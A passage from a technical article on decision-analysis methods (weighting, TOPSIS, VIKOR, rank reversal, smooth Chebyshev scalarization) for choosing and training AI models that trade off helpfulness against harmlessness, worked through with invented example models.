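If the weight is raised to the power p along with the shortfall, a 2 to 1 priority acts as 4 to 1 at p = 2 and as 8 to 1 at p = 3. If the weight is outside the power, it stays at 2 to 1 for every finite p, but the effect of any difference between the shortfalls grows with p and eventually outweighs it. By p = 10, a shortfall 8 percent larger than the other is enough to cancel a 2 to 1 weight.

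Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, put the weight outside the p-th power and point out that it has no effect at p = infinity. Their weights represent the social influence of each member of a group, so at p = infinity the smallest member counts as much as the largest, which matters a good deal if the members are countries.

With harmlessness at twice the weight of helpfulness, the two conventions choose these models:

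| p | Weight outside the power | Weight inside the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 | C | C |
| 3 | B | C |
| infinity | B | C |

At a ratio of 1.3 to 1, the two forms give different results even at p = 2, where B ranks first under the outside form and C ranks first under the inside form.

### Asking people for weights

The simplest way to get weights is *direct rating*. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, describe a common version called SMART, which the psychologist Ward Edwards published in 1977. A person ranks the objectives, gives the least important one 10 points, and scores the others higher in proportion to their importance. Dividing each score by the total gives weights that sum to 1. In the basic version, the person isn't asked to consider how much the options differ, so the scores measure how much they care about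 each objective in general.

*Swing weighting* bases the weights on each objective's actual range from worst to best. The person imagines an option with the worst level on every objective and picks the objective they would most like to raise to its best level. They give that improvement, called a swing, 100 points and score the other swings against it. For models A, B and C, the imaginary option is (62, 60), and the swings are 33 points of helpfulness and 32 of harmlessness. If the developer gives the harmlessness swing 100 and the helpfulness swing 50, the weights are 2/3 for harmlessness and 1/3 for helpfulness. These weights apply to min-max scores over those same ranges.

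The *trade-off procedure*, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, never asks for a weight. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, give its steps. Suppose that harmlessness has the more important swing. The developer considers a model at (95, 60) and says how harmless a model with only 62 for helpfulness would have to be to be equally good. If the answer is 76, half the harmlessness range is worth the whole helpfulness range, so helpfulness gets half the weight of harmlessness. (This assumes that each point within a range is worth the same. If not, the analyst first has to find out how value rises along the range.)

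The *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from ratios of importance. A person compares the objectives two at a time, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme), and software calculates weights to fit all the ratios. A developer might rate harmlessness as 3 times as important as helpfulness and 4 times as important as honesty, and helpfulness as twice as important as honesty. These answers conflict, because the first and last imply that harmlessness is 6 times as important as honesty, rather than 4. The standard calculation reconciles them by giving 62 percent of the weight to harmlessness, 24 to helpfulness and 14 to honesty. Sun and colleagues note that users of this method read a weight as an objective's marginal contribution to the total value, and typically assume a ratio scale. A learned reward isn't on a ratio scale, because it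 has no natural zero.

Jafar Rezaei's *best-worst method* needs fewer comparisons than rating every pair, 17 instead of 45 for ten objectives. The person compares the most important objective with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important, again from 1 to 9. An optimization then finds the weights that make the largest mismatch with these ratings as small as possible. As in the analytic hierarchy process, people rate importance, so whether they think about ranges depends on how the analyst words the question.

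Swing weighting and the trade-off procedure both assume a weighted sum. A developer who collects weights this way and then sets p = 2 changes the exchange rates that people agreed to.

### Importance without a range

Weights on min-max scores have to change when the range does. A developer who scored the harmlessness swing at 100 and the helpfulness swing at 50 gave harmlessness 67 percent of the weight. Once the unsafe model D stretches the harmlessness range to 72 points, the developer should score the harmlessness swing at 225 and keep helpfulness at 50, which gives harmlessness 82 percent of the weight.

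Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, tested whether people make this correction. Students weighted six attributes of apartments and of sites for a gas plant, then weighted them again after the researchers changed the range of one attribute. The researchers told them to take ranges into account. Of 40 new weights, 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. The required changes were usually small, so the wrong weights changed the best option in only 3 of the 40 cases.

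A second experiment simplified the problem to three cars that differed in fuel economy and weight, with fuel economy given two-thirds of the total importance. The researchers then doubled every car's mileage, which should have raised that share to 80 percent. They asked 34 students whether the importance weights should change, and 24 said no while 5 gave exactly the right answer. A second group received instructions implying that a change was necessary, and 14 of its 21 usable answers were in the wrong direction, although the wording may have confused people.

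Later researchers measured the correction with an index that is 0 if people don't adjust their weights at all and 1 if they adjust them fully. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that two studies found averages of 0.34. It also reports that *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) found an index of 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. People adjust their weights more fully the more a question forces them to compare one improvement with another.

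Monat illustrates the error's effect with a choice between three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts 70 percent of the weight on price and 10 percent each on fuel economy, performance and style. Min-max scaling stretches the $200 price difference across the full range from 0 to 10. The cheapest car then beats the most expensive by 7 points to 3, despite being worst or tied for worst on everything else. With a full correction, the weight on price falls to 18 percent and the most expensive car wins easily. With a correction of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

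Some researchers concluded from this evidence that analysts should stop asking about importance. Monat would instead keep importance weights and change the scales, so that 0 and 10 stand for the worst and best levels the person has in mind from experience. This fits the finding that people treat importance as a stable property of an objective. But von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights based on other ranges.

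Swing weights can be used on fixed scales without accounting for the range twice, which is another of Monat's concerns. The effective weight is w_i/s_i, where s_i is the length of the scale, and it is correct only if people judged w_i over that same length. A developer who fixes harmlessness at 0 to 100 should therefore ask what the whole move from 0 to 100 is worth. Few people can picture a model at 0, which is a good reason to choose narrower endpoints that they can picture.

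### The same people, different weights

Rezaei and colleagues asked 146 university students in Tehran, nearly all of whom studied management or industrial engineering, to weight cost, time, environmental friendliness and comfort in choosing how to cross the city. Each student used direct rating, swing weighting and the best-worst method, in random order. For the 84 students who named the same most and least important attributes every time, the average weights were:

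| Method | Most important | Second | Third | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.425 | 0.304 | 0.207 | 0.065 |
| Swing weighting | 0.367 | 0.292 | 0.222 | 0.119 |
| Best-worst | 0.555 | 0.240 | 0.144 | 0.061 |

The same people gave their top attribute about three times the weight of their bottom one when they used swing weighting, and about nine times when they used the best-worst method. With two objectives and p = 1, raising the weight on harmlessness from 37 to 55 percent would be enough to change the choice from model A to model C.

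Rezaei and colleagues blame *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Direct rating starts at 10, and about 55 percent of the students gave scores below 50. Swing weighting starts at 100, and only about 17 percent did. They argue that both starting points squeeze the weights together and that the best-worst method, which has an anchor at each end, is less biased because its weights are more spread out. The claim about the starting points is convincing. The claim that the best-worst method is less biased is weaker, because nobody knows the students' true weights, and a method could also spread them too far. Students also answer different questions in direct rating and swing weighting, so some of the difference between the two sets of scores may not be bias.

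The trade-off procedure also has an anchor, the attribute people use as a yardstick. Sun and colleagues had 336 people in six European countries weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops when choosing an apartment. Each person made the comparisons once with their most important attribute as the yardstick and once with their least important. Consistent answers would give the same weights both times. The attribute of middle importance received an average weight of 0.272 when the yardstick was the most important attribute and 0.331 when it was the least important, and for one person the difference was 0.66. Combining both sets of answers gave an average of 0.299. Sun and colleagues count this as a reduction in bias. It probably is one if the two errors are about the same size, but the combined weight would usually fall between the other two even if the true weight did not.

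Equal weights don't avoid these problems. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) treats the tendency to give different attributes the same weight as a bias in its own right.

### Weights computed from the scores

Some analysts avoid asking anyone and calculate the weights from the scores of the options. *Entropy weighting* is the usual method. For m models, let s_ij be model j's share of the total score on criterion i. Then

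$$E_i = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_j s_{ij}\ln s_{ij}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1-E_i}{\sum_k (1-E_k)}$$

The entropy E_i is 1 when every model has the same share and falls as the shares become more unequal, so a criterion gets more weight the more it separates the models. *CRITIC* (criteria importance through intercriteria correlation) multiplies each criterion's standard deviation, usually after min-max scaling, by a term that grows as the criterion conflicts with the others:

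$$w_i \propto \sigma_i \sum_k (1 - r_{ik})$$

Here r_ik is the correlation between criteria i and k. With only two criteria, the conflict term is the same for both, so their relative weights depend only on their spreads.

Suppose that three models score (95, 20), (76, 20) and (62, 20) for helpfulness and harmlessness. All three are dangerous, yet entropy weighting gives harmlessness a weight of zero because the models' harmlessness scores are identical. CRITIC does the same because the standard deviation of those scores is zero. The ranking of these three models is unaffected, since an equal shortfall in harmlessness adds the same amount to each. The problem arises when someone reads the weights as importance or uses them elsewhere. If a fourth model scores (90, 85), the old weights rank it below the model at (95, 20). If the analyst recalculates the entropy weights with the fourth model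 included, the weight on harmlessness rises from 0 to 95 percent.

For A, B and C, entropy weighting splits the weight almost exactly in half. Adding D, at (90, 20), raises the weight on harmlessness to 89 percent, even though nobody's values have changed. Spread is a reasonable guide for an evaluator who wants to know which tests distinguish the current models, but not for a developer deciding how much safety to give up. The weights also depend on where zero is, so the entropy formula has no clear meaning for learned rewards, whose zero is arbitrary.

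### Weights learned from choices

A more promising source is what people say about particular answers. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, propose showing a person two answers and asking on which objective they differ most and which answer is better on it. Their model assumes that the probability of naming objective i is proportional to

$$\exp\left(w_i\,\lvert r_i(y_1) - r_i(y_2)\rvert\right)$$

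where r_i is the reward for that objective and the weights sum to 1. The software then picks the weights that make the recorded answers most likely. If two answers differ by 2 units in helpfulness and 1 in harmlessness, equal weights predict that 62 percent of people will name helpfulness. If only half do, the estimate gives harmlessness twice the weight.

Xiong and Singh prove that training with weights estimated this way approaches the best possible result as data accumulate, provided that people answer as the model assumes. But someone who takes the question literally will name the largest difference and ignore importance. The paper's comparisons of trained models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour use preset weights, from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), so they don't test the estimated weights.

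*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) lets an algorithm adjust the weights during training to explore more of the Pareto-optimal trade-offs. It reports better results in fewer steps than with fixed weights. Weights of this kind steer the search and are not a statement of priorities.

Analysts can also infer weights from choices between whole options, without asking people about "importance", but the inferred weights depend on the exponent p. If a developer is exactly indifferent between A and B, and distances are measured from (100, 100), the weights at p = 1 must satisfy 5w₁ + 40w₂ = 24w₁ + 26w₂, so harmlessness has 1.36 times the weight of helpfulness. At p = 2, with the weights applied after squaring, the equation is 25w₁ + 1600w₂ = 576w₁ + 676w₂, and the same judgement implies that harmlessness has only 0.60 times the weight of helpfulness.

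## TOPSIS and VIKOR: ranking with two distances

Most ideal-point methods measure each option's distance from one reference point, using one exponent. TOPSIS and VIKOR, two well-known methods for ranking a fixed list of options, each combine two distances. TOPSIS uses p = 2 and measures from both the ideal and the anti-ideal. VIKOR measures only from the ideal, using both p = 1 and p = infinity. Engineers use TOPSIS to choose suppliers, transport routes and parts for wind power plants, according to IEEE's *Topsis*.

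### TOPSIS step by step

The input is a *decision matrix*, a table in which f_ij is the score of model j on criterion i, together with weights that add up to 1. Opricovic and Tzeng (2004), in *Compromise solution by MCDM methods*, set out the standard calculation. The user applies vector normalization to each score and multiplies the result by the weight:

$$x_{ij} = w_i\,\frac{f_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k f_{ik}^2}}$$

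The largest x_ij on each criterion gives the ideal, x_i⁺, and the smallest gives the anti-ideal, x_i⁻. (On a criterion such as cost, where less is better, the two swap.) The next step is to find each model's straight-line distance from both points:

$$D_j^{+} = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij} - x_i^{+})^2}, \qquad D_j^{-} = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij} - x_i^{-})^2}$$

The *closeness* of a model is its distance from the anti-ideal as a share of the two distances together:

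$$c_j = \frac{D_j^{-}}{D_j^{+} + D_j^{-}}$$

Closeness runs from 0 at the anti-ideal to 1 at the ideal, and the model with the highest closeness ranks first. With equal weights, the three invented models come out as follows:

| Model | Weighted scores | Distance from ideal | Distance from anti-ideal | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.348, 0.227) | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.500 |
| B | (0.278, 0.279) | 0.097 | 0.074 | 0.431 |
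| C | (0.227, 0.347) | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.500 |

A ranks first, ahead of C by about 0.0001. B is the nearest of the three to the ideal, but it ranks last because it is also the nearest to the anti-ideal. B is a counterexample to a textbook claim from 2000, quoted by Opricovic and Tzeng, that the option nearest the ideal is guaranteed to be the farthest from the anti-ideal.

### Why the balanced model comes last

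B scores 14 points above the worst score on each criterion, while A scores 33 points above it on helpfulness and matches it on harmlessness. In raw points, B's straight-line distance from the anti-ideal is 19.8 and A's is 33. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than two moderate ones, which favours balanced models when the gaps are shortfalls from the ideal and lopsided models when they are leads over the anti-ideal.

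*Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that each criterion runs from 0 at the anti-ideal to 1 at the ideal, with equal weights. If M is the mean of a model's scaled scores and σ is their standard deviation, its closeness is

$$c = \frac{\sqrt{M^2 + \sigma^2}}{\sqrt{(1-M)^2 + \sigma^2} + \sqrt{M^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

A model with a mean of exactly 0.5 has a closeness of 0.5, however uneven its scores are. For any other mean, unevenness pulls the closeness toward 0.5. It therefore hurts a model whose mean is above 0.5 and helps one whose mean is below. Scaled scores of 0.9 and 0, for example, give a closeness of 0.472, while 0.45 and 0.45 give only 0.450. (*Utility Inspired Generalizations of TOPSIS* (2025) extends the relation to unequal weights.)

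A and C both have a mean of 0.5. B has a mean of 0.431 and its scores are nearly even, so its closeness is also 0.431. TOPSIS therefore ranks B last because of its slightly lower average, just as a weighted sum does. A developer who chose TOPSIS because straight-line distance favours balance would not get that benefit here.

### How much the anti-ideal should count

Opricovic and Tzeng criticize TOPSIS mainly for adding the two distances without considering their relative importance. They repeat Zeleny's view that people try to get as close as possible to the ideal, and argue that people aim to be far from the worst point only in particular situations.

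Their example is a novice climber choosing between three mountains, who wants low risk and high altitude and weights them equally. They then rescore the same mountains by adding 5 to every risk rating and measuring altitude in kilometres above a foothill at 1,000 metres. TOPSIS gives these results:

| Mountain | Risk (1 to 5) | Altitude | Closeness | Closeness after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
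| Low | 1 | 3,000 m | 0.762 | 0.489 |
| Middle | 2 | 3,750 m | 0.722 | 0.612 |
| High | 5 | 4,500 m | 0.238 | 0.511 |

The winner has changed even though the mountains are the same. In the first version, the middle mountain is also slightly nearer the ideal than the low one (0.108 against 0.114), but it loses because the low one is farther from the anti-ideal (0.365 against 0.280).

The example is better evidence against vector normalization than against the second distance. When Opricovic and Tzeng divided by each criterion's range instead, TOPSIS chose the middle mountain under both sets of scores. Model B is a clearer example of their point about the second distance, because it ranks last under either normalization.

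A model can be far from the anti-ideal and still have the worst score on one value, because the anti-ideal combines the worst scores on all of them. Model A has the lowest harmlessness on the list, and its distance from the anti-ideal comes entirely from its helpfulness. A developer who wants to avoid unsafe models needs a minimum score for harmlessness, which TOPSIS doesn't set.

Weighting the two distances by constants does not change the TOPSIS order, because ranking by closeness is the same as ranking by the ratio D⁻/D⁺. Raising one distance to a power can change the order. If the user ranks by (D⁻)^β/D⁺, β = 1 gives the TOPSIS order, β = 0 ignores the anti-ideal, and B wins when β is below about 0.44. It is hard to see how a user would choose β except by looking at which model wins.

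### VIKOR

Serafim Opricovic developed VIKOR, whose name is a Serbian abbreviation for multi-criteria optimization and compromise solution. It scales each shortfall by the range between the best observed score f_i⁺ and the worst f_i⁻, and then computes the total and the largest weighted shortfall:

$$S_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{f_i^{+} - f_{ij}}{f_i^{+} - f_i^{-}}, \qquad R_j = \max_i\; w_i\,\frac{f_i^{+} - f_{ij}}{f_i^{+} - f_i^{-}}$$

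Opricovic and Tzeng treat the criteria like voters. The option with the smallest S has the greatest "group utility" for the majority, and the one with the smallest R leaves the least "individual regret" for an opponent. VIKOR then rescales S and R across the options and mixes them:

$$Q_j = v\,\frac{S_j - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} + (1-v)\,\frac{R_j - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

The option with the lowest Q is best. The parameter v sets how much weight the total shortfall gets relative to the worst single shortfall. Opricovic and Tzeng use 0.5, which they call deciding "by consensus". They describe higher values as majority voting and lower ones as voting with a veto.

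The option with the lowest Q becomes the sole compromise only if it passes two tests:

- **Advantage:** its Q is lower than the runner-up's by at least 1/(J − 1), where J is the number of options.
- **Stability:** it also ranks first on S, on R or on both.

If only the stability test fails, VIKOR returns the top two options. If the advantage test fails, it returns every option whose Q is within 1/(J − 1) of the best.

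With equal weights, A and C both have S = 0.5 and R = 0.5, while B has S = 0.569 and R = 0.288. B is worst on total shortfall, S, and best on largest shortfall, R, so at v = 0.5 all three models have Q = 0.5 and VIKOR returns all of them. It returns only B when v is 0.25 or less, A and C when v is 0.75 or more, and all three for any value in between.

This result reflects the data better than the 0.0001 lead under TOPSIS, because the data don't single out one model when three are good in different ways and the user has no firm view about balance. VIKOR also reports *weight stability intervals*, which show how far a weight can move before the result changes. In the mountain example, the middle mountain stays the sole compromise as long as risk has between 41.5 and 63 percent of the weight.

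The rescaling of S and R is harder to defend. Across the three models, S varies by only 0.069 and R by 0.212, but VIKOR stretches both to the full range from 0 to 1. A small disadvantage in the total therefore counts as much as a large advantage in the worst shortfall. If the user combined S and R without rescaling, B would score best until v reached about 0.75, instead of 0.5.

### Adding a harmful model

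Adding model D, at (90, 20), changes both rankings even though A beats D on both criteria:

| Model | TOPSIS closeness without D | With D | VIKOR Q without D | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.431 | 0.699 | 0.5 | 0.388 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.727 | 0.5 | 0.893 |
| D | | 0.241 | | 1 |

In TOPSIS, adding D moves C into first place, raises B from last to second, and drops A from first to third. In VIKOR, it breaks the three-way tie and makes A the sole compromise. Adding D also changed the min-max compromise programming choice from B to A, so it helps A in two of the methods and C in the other.

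VIKOR divides by the range, as min-max compromise programming does. Adding D widens the harmlessness range, so A's weakness in harmlessness looks smaller. In TOPSIS, adding D raises the divisor for helpfulness and lowers the anti-ideal's harmlessness from 60 to 20. C's distance from the anti-ideal rises from 0.121 to 0.269, while A's rises only to 0.180.

The shift in the anti-ideal is enough to cause a reversal by itself. If the user divides each score by the largest on its criterion, adding D changes neither the divisors nor the ideal, yet the order still changes from C, A, B to C, B, A. With min-max scaling, TOPSIS instead ranks A first at 0.720, followed by B at 0.579 and C at 0.500. The normalization formula therefore determines whether adding a harmful model benefits the most helpful model or the most harmless one.

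VIKOR's advantage test has a further weakness. Adding D lowers the required lead from 0.5 to 0.333. B's Q of 0.388 would have kept it in the compromise set under the old threshold but excludes it under the new one. With eleven models, a lead of 0.1 would be enough, so an evaluator could make a clear winner more likely just by adding entries to the list.

### How often ranks reverse

Most studies of rank reversal in TOPSIS rest on one or a few worked examples, which show that it can happen but not how often. *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS* (Shih, Shyur and Hu, 2026) reviews these studies and a few broader ones. Zanakis and colleagues compared eight methods in a 1998 simulation, where a weighted sum and a weighted product performed best and TOPSIS was in the next group. Kuo later examined the four distances TOPSIS uses to compare two options. These distances can be ordered by size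 in 24 ways, and in 8 of them the order alone doesn't determine which option ranks higher. Those are the cases where a small shift of the ideal or anti-ideal could change the result.

Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024) simulated thirty versions of twelve methods in *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal*. For methods that start from scores on each criterion, as TOPSIS does, deleting the first- or last-ranked option was more likely to reverse the order of other options than deleting one from the middle. This is presumably because options at the ends of a ranking more often hold the best or worst scores, which set the reference points. This is a problem for rankings of AI models, because new models tend to enter at the top and evaluators tend to retire old ones from the bottom.

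Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, ranked four fighter aircraft on speed, range and payload, then added a fifth and gradually increased its range. With min-max scaling and straight-line distances, the best of the original four fell behind one of the others once the fifth aircraft's range reached 2.6 times the previous best. With p = 1, this reversal came at 2.0 times. With Chebyshev distances, it didn't occur at any range they tried, up to 3 times the previous best. Dividing by the largest score, with the anti-ideal fixed at zero, prevented the reversal for all three distances, even at 10 times the previous best range.

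Shyur and Shih conclude that Chebyshev distance can be the best choice for users who mainly want to avoid reversals, though they also show that it can still produce them. With min-max scaling, it does so for the invented models, where adding D lifts B from last place, at 0.432, to 0.566, ahead of C at 0.500. Chebyshev distance also discards a lot of information. In the aircraft example, it tied two aircraft for first place, although straight-line distance had ranked them first and third.

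Shih and colleagues used the same aircraft to work out when a reversal is possible. When a new option raises the best score on one criterion, an existing option ranked just ahead of another can lose its lead only if it is the better of the two on that criterion, because the change shrinks its advantage there. Two aircraft with closeness of 0.380 and 0.378 swapped places once the new aircraft's range exceeded 1.2 times the previous best.

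They advise users to check for reversals when the gap in closeness is below about 0.001. That threshold is much too low. The gap was 0.002 in their own example, 0.09 in Shyur and Shih's, and 0.07 when D reversed A and B. Their four scenarios also cover only new alternatives that raise the best scores or leave them unchanged, whereas D caused the reversal by lowering the worst.

### How normalization changes TOPSIS rankings

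Changing the normalization formula can change the ranking even when the options stay the same. The two aircraft papers put the second- and third-place aircraft in opposite order because one divided by the largest score and the other used min-max scaling. *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (2026) tested this more widely, ranking ten invented options on four criteria with seven formulas and equal weights. The rank correlation between pairs of rankings ranged from 0.479 to 1.000, where 1 means an identical order.

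The same two options took the top places under every formula, and another two always came last. The option whose rank varied most had an extremely good score on one criterion and a very poor one on another. When the study halved that option's best score, it fell one to four places, depending on the formula. Since the study built its data to include extreme values, the correlations don't show how much a typical ranking would change. The results do suggest that the choice of formula matters little for a model that scores well on every criterion, but may affect the rank of one that excels on some and does poorly on others.

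Much of the disagreement came from how the formulas treat criteria where less is better. Some subtract the scaled score from 1, and others use its reciprocal. Suppose two AI models break a safety rule in 1 percent and 2 percent of tests. Subtraction turns these rates into 0.99 and 0.98, which are nearly equal. The reciprocals of the original rates are 100 and 50, so the first model looks twice as good. In the study, the vector and sum formulas gave identical rankings when both used reciprocals, but the correlation fell to 0.491 when only the vector formula did.

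### Fixing the reference points

Shyur and Shih sort the proposed fixes into five classes, according to which step of TOPSIS they change. Most change the normalization or the way the user finds the ideal and anti-ideal. Kong (2011) proposed adding fictitious options with extreme scores, so that real options can't move the reference points. García-Cascales and Lamata (2012), in *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, also modified the algorithm and gave a general proof for their changes. Others have taken the best and worst scores from historical records, which works until a new option scores outside the recorded range.

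Shih and colleagues conclude that fixing both the ideal and the anti-ideal is necessary and sufficient to eliminate reversals. The user has to fix them in the original units. Under min-max scaling, the ideal is always 1 and the anti-ideal 0 on every criterion, but adding D still changes the ranking because it changes which original scores those numbers represent.

With harmlessness and helpfulness both fixed at 0 to 100, TOPSIS ranks B first at 0.750, C second at 0.741 and A third at 0.736, whether or not D is on the list. The bottom of the scale still matters, however. If the ideal stays at (100, 100) and the anti-ideal moves up, the closeness values are:

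| Anti-ideal | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.736 | 0.750 | 0.741 | B |
| (35, 35) | 0.617 | 0.615 | 0.619 | C |
| (50, 50) | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.529 | A |

The two criteria have equal scales in every row, so B is always nearest to the ideal, and only the distance from the anti-ideal changes the winner. When the anti-ideal is far below all the models, the ratios between their distances from it are close to 1, so the distance from the ideal decides the winner. As the anti-ideal gets closer, differences in the distance from it matter more. A developer who uses this repair has to justify the bottom of each scale as carefully as the top. The bottom must also lie at or below every score that might appear, which rules out the last two anti-ideals if D is a candidate.

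In *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues drop the anti-ideal and measure only the distance from the ideal. They argue that scores and weights don't fully define a problem until someone also states the lowest and highest possible score on each criterion. On each criterion, SPOTIS divides an option's distance from a fixed ideal by the stated range, then takes the weighted average across criteria. Each option's result depends only on its own scores and the fixed bounds, so adding or removing another option can't change it.

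The drawback of SPOTIS is that it doesn't favor balanced options. When the ideal is the best end of every scale, its average is the p = 1 distance, so it ranks options as a weighted sum does and can never rank B first. A user who wants both stability and balance could keep the fixed bounds and use p = 2. Dezert and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the bounds is an open question. They suggest asking experts and then testing how far the bounds can move before the ranking changes.

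### Are some reversals reasonable?

Opricovic and Tzeng write that the effect of adding or removing options "seems logical" if the ranking is a competition. A contest result can legitimately describe how the entrants compare with one another, as when a teacher grades on a curve. Such a result doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether A or C would serve users better, since neither model behaves differently after D enters.

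Reversals are also unwelcome when options appear or disappear for unrelated reasons. *TOPSIS-based dynamic approach for mobile network interface selection* considers a phone that repeatedly ranks the networks in range. If a poor network disconnects, the order of the better ones can change even though their quality has not changed. The study's modified versions of TOPSIS reduced or eliminated such reversals in simulations.

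Shih and colleagues offer a different defence. They point out that in published examples of reversal, each option often beats every other on at least one criterion, and they doubt that a change of order among such options is a true reversal. In one well-known example, each of four options is the best on a different one of the four criteria, so any of them could rank first under some set of weights.

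But the weights in these examples stay the same, so the fact that other weights would give other orders doesn't explain the change. The defence would also justify every reversal in TOPSIS, because reversals only happen between two options that each beat the other on some criterion. If one option is better than another on some criterion and worse on none, it is always nearer the ideal and farther from the anti-ideal, wherever those points lie, so TOPSIS always ranks it higher.

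A better defence is that a new option can give evaluators information. Evaluators who had never seen a harmlessness score below 60 might learn from D that much worse models exist, and might reasonably think better of A. Min-max TOPSIS does raise A to a clear first place when D is added, but the standard version drops it to third. Evaluators who have learned something from D should themselves revise the weights or the ends of the scales and state the reason, because the formula can move the ranking the opposite way.

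## Training language models toward an ideal point

Ranking methods choose among models that already exist. Developers can also use distance from an ideal point during training, as the quantity to minimize. The options are then all the models that a network's parameters could produce. There are too many to list, so the developer needs a formula that shows, at every step, which change would be an improvement.

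### How several rewards enter training

Developers usually start from separate human judgements on each objective. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses, has 83,400 entries that compare two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each kind of judgement trains its own reward model, and a scalarization turns the scores that these models give an answer into a single number s. Training makes answers with a high s more likely, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. (Some methods combine the gradients, the directions of parameter change that would raise each reward fastest. This costs extra computation for every objective.)

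Raising s doesn't raise every reward. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for what happens to reward r_i after a small training step of size η:

$$\Delta r_i \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, s)$$

The covariance is taken over the model's own answers to a prompt and averaged across prompts. A reward rises if answers with a high s tend to do well on it, and falls if they tend to do badly. Suppose that a model has two ways of answering a mathematics question, with rewards from 0 to 1:

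| Answer | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity | Sum | Largest shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

If s is the plain sum of the rewards, training steadily favours the wrong answer, because the two easy rewards together outweigh accuracy. With the Chebyshev distance, training favours the correct answer by a small margin.

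### What a weighted sum misses

The usual argument for training with a Chebyshev distance, that a weighted sum can't select unsupported options such as model B, is weaker for language models than it looks. A language model picks its answers at random, so one model could in principle mix A's and C's kinds of answer and do better than B on average, just as random routing between A and C would. If training could produce every such mixture, every Pareto-optimal trade-off in average rewards would be supported. Real networks may not be able to reach every mixture, and Lu and Jiang note that proofs that a weighted sum can recover every trade-off rely on strong assumptions about randomness.

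A more practical objection to weights is that a slight change in them can switch the result from pure C to pure A, with no mixture in between. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes this switch less abrupt, but the developer still has to find the right weights by trial and error.

The result also depends on whether the developer measures distance for each answer or for the average rewards. If A, B and C are three kinds of answer, B has the smallest Chebyshev distance when each answer is measured separately. But a model that splits its answers about evenly between A and C has a smaller distance on average rewards than one that always gives B, even though none of its answers is balanced. A developer who worries about individual harmful answers should score each answer, since an average lets very harmless answers offset harmful ones.

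### The smooth Chebyshev objective

The Chebyshev distance is awkward to train on because it depends only on the largest weighted shortfall. Training works on that objective alone until another falls further behind, and then the gradient jumps. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. For rewards r_i, ideal values z_i and weights w_i, the quantity to maximize is

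$$S = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{w_i(z_i - r_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

The exponential makes large shortfalls dominate the sum, and the positive number μ sets how strongly they do so. Write x_i for the weighted shortfall w_i(z_i − r_i). With m objectives, the sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most m times that term. Taking logarithms and multiplying by μ gives

$$\max_i x_i \;\le\; -S \;\le\; \max_i x_i + \mu\log m$$

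As μ approaches zero, the gap between the two bounds closes and −S becomes the Chebyshev distance. When μ is very large, exp(x_i/μ) is close to 1 + x_i/μ, and so

$$-S \;\approx\; \mu\log m + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i$$

The first term is the same for every model and the factor 1/m doesn't affect the order, so the formula ranks models as a weighted sum does. With both weights at 1 and an ideal of (100, 100), −S for the three invented models is:

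| μ | A | B | C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 38.0 | B |
| 10 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 38.5 | B |
| 70 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 73.1 | C |
| 100 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.4 | A |

B wins until μ reaches about 55, C wins from there to about 80, and A wins above that. The same three winners appeared in the opposite order as the exponent p rose from 1, so raising μ has much the same effect as lowering p. But μ depends on the scale of the scores. If the developer rescores the models from 0 to 1, the switch away from B comes at about 0.55 instead of 55.

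The exchange rate shows what μ means. For small changes, one point of harmlessness (objective 2) is worth this many points of helpfulness (objective 1):

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}\exp\left(\frac{w_2 d_2 - w_1 d_1}{\mu}\right)$$

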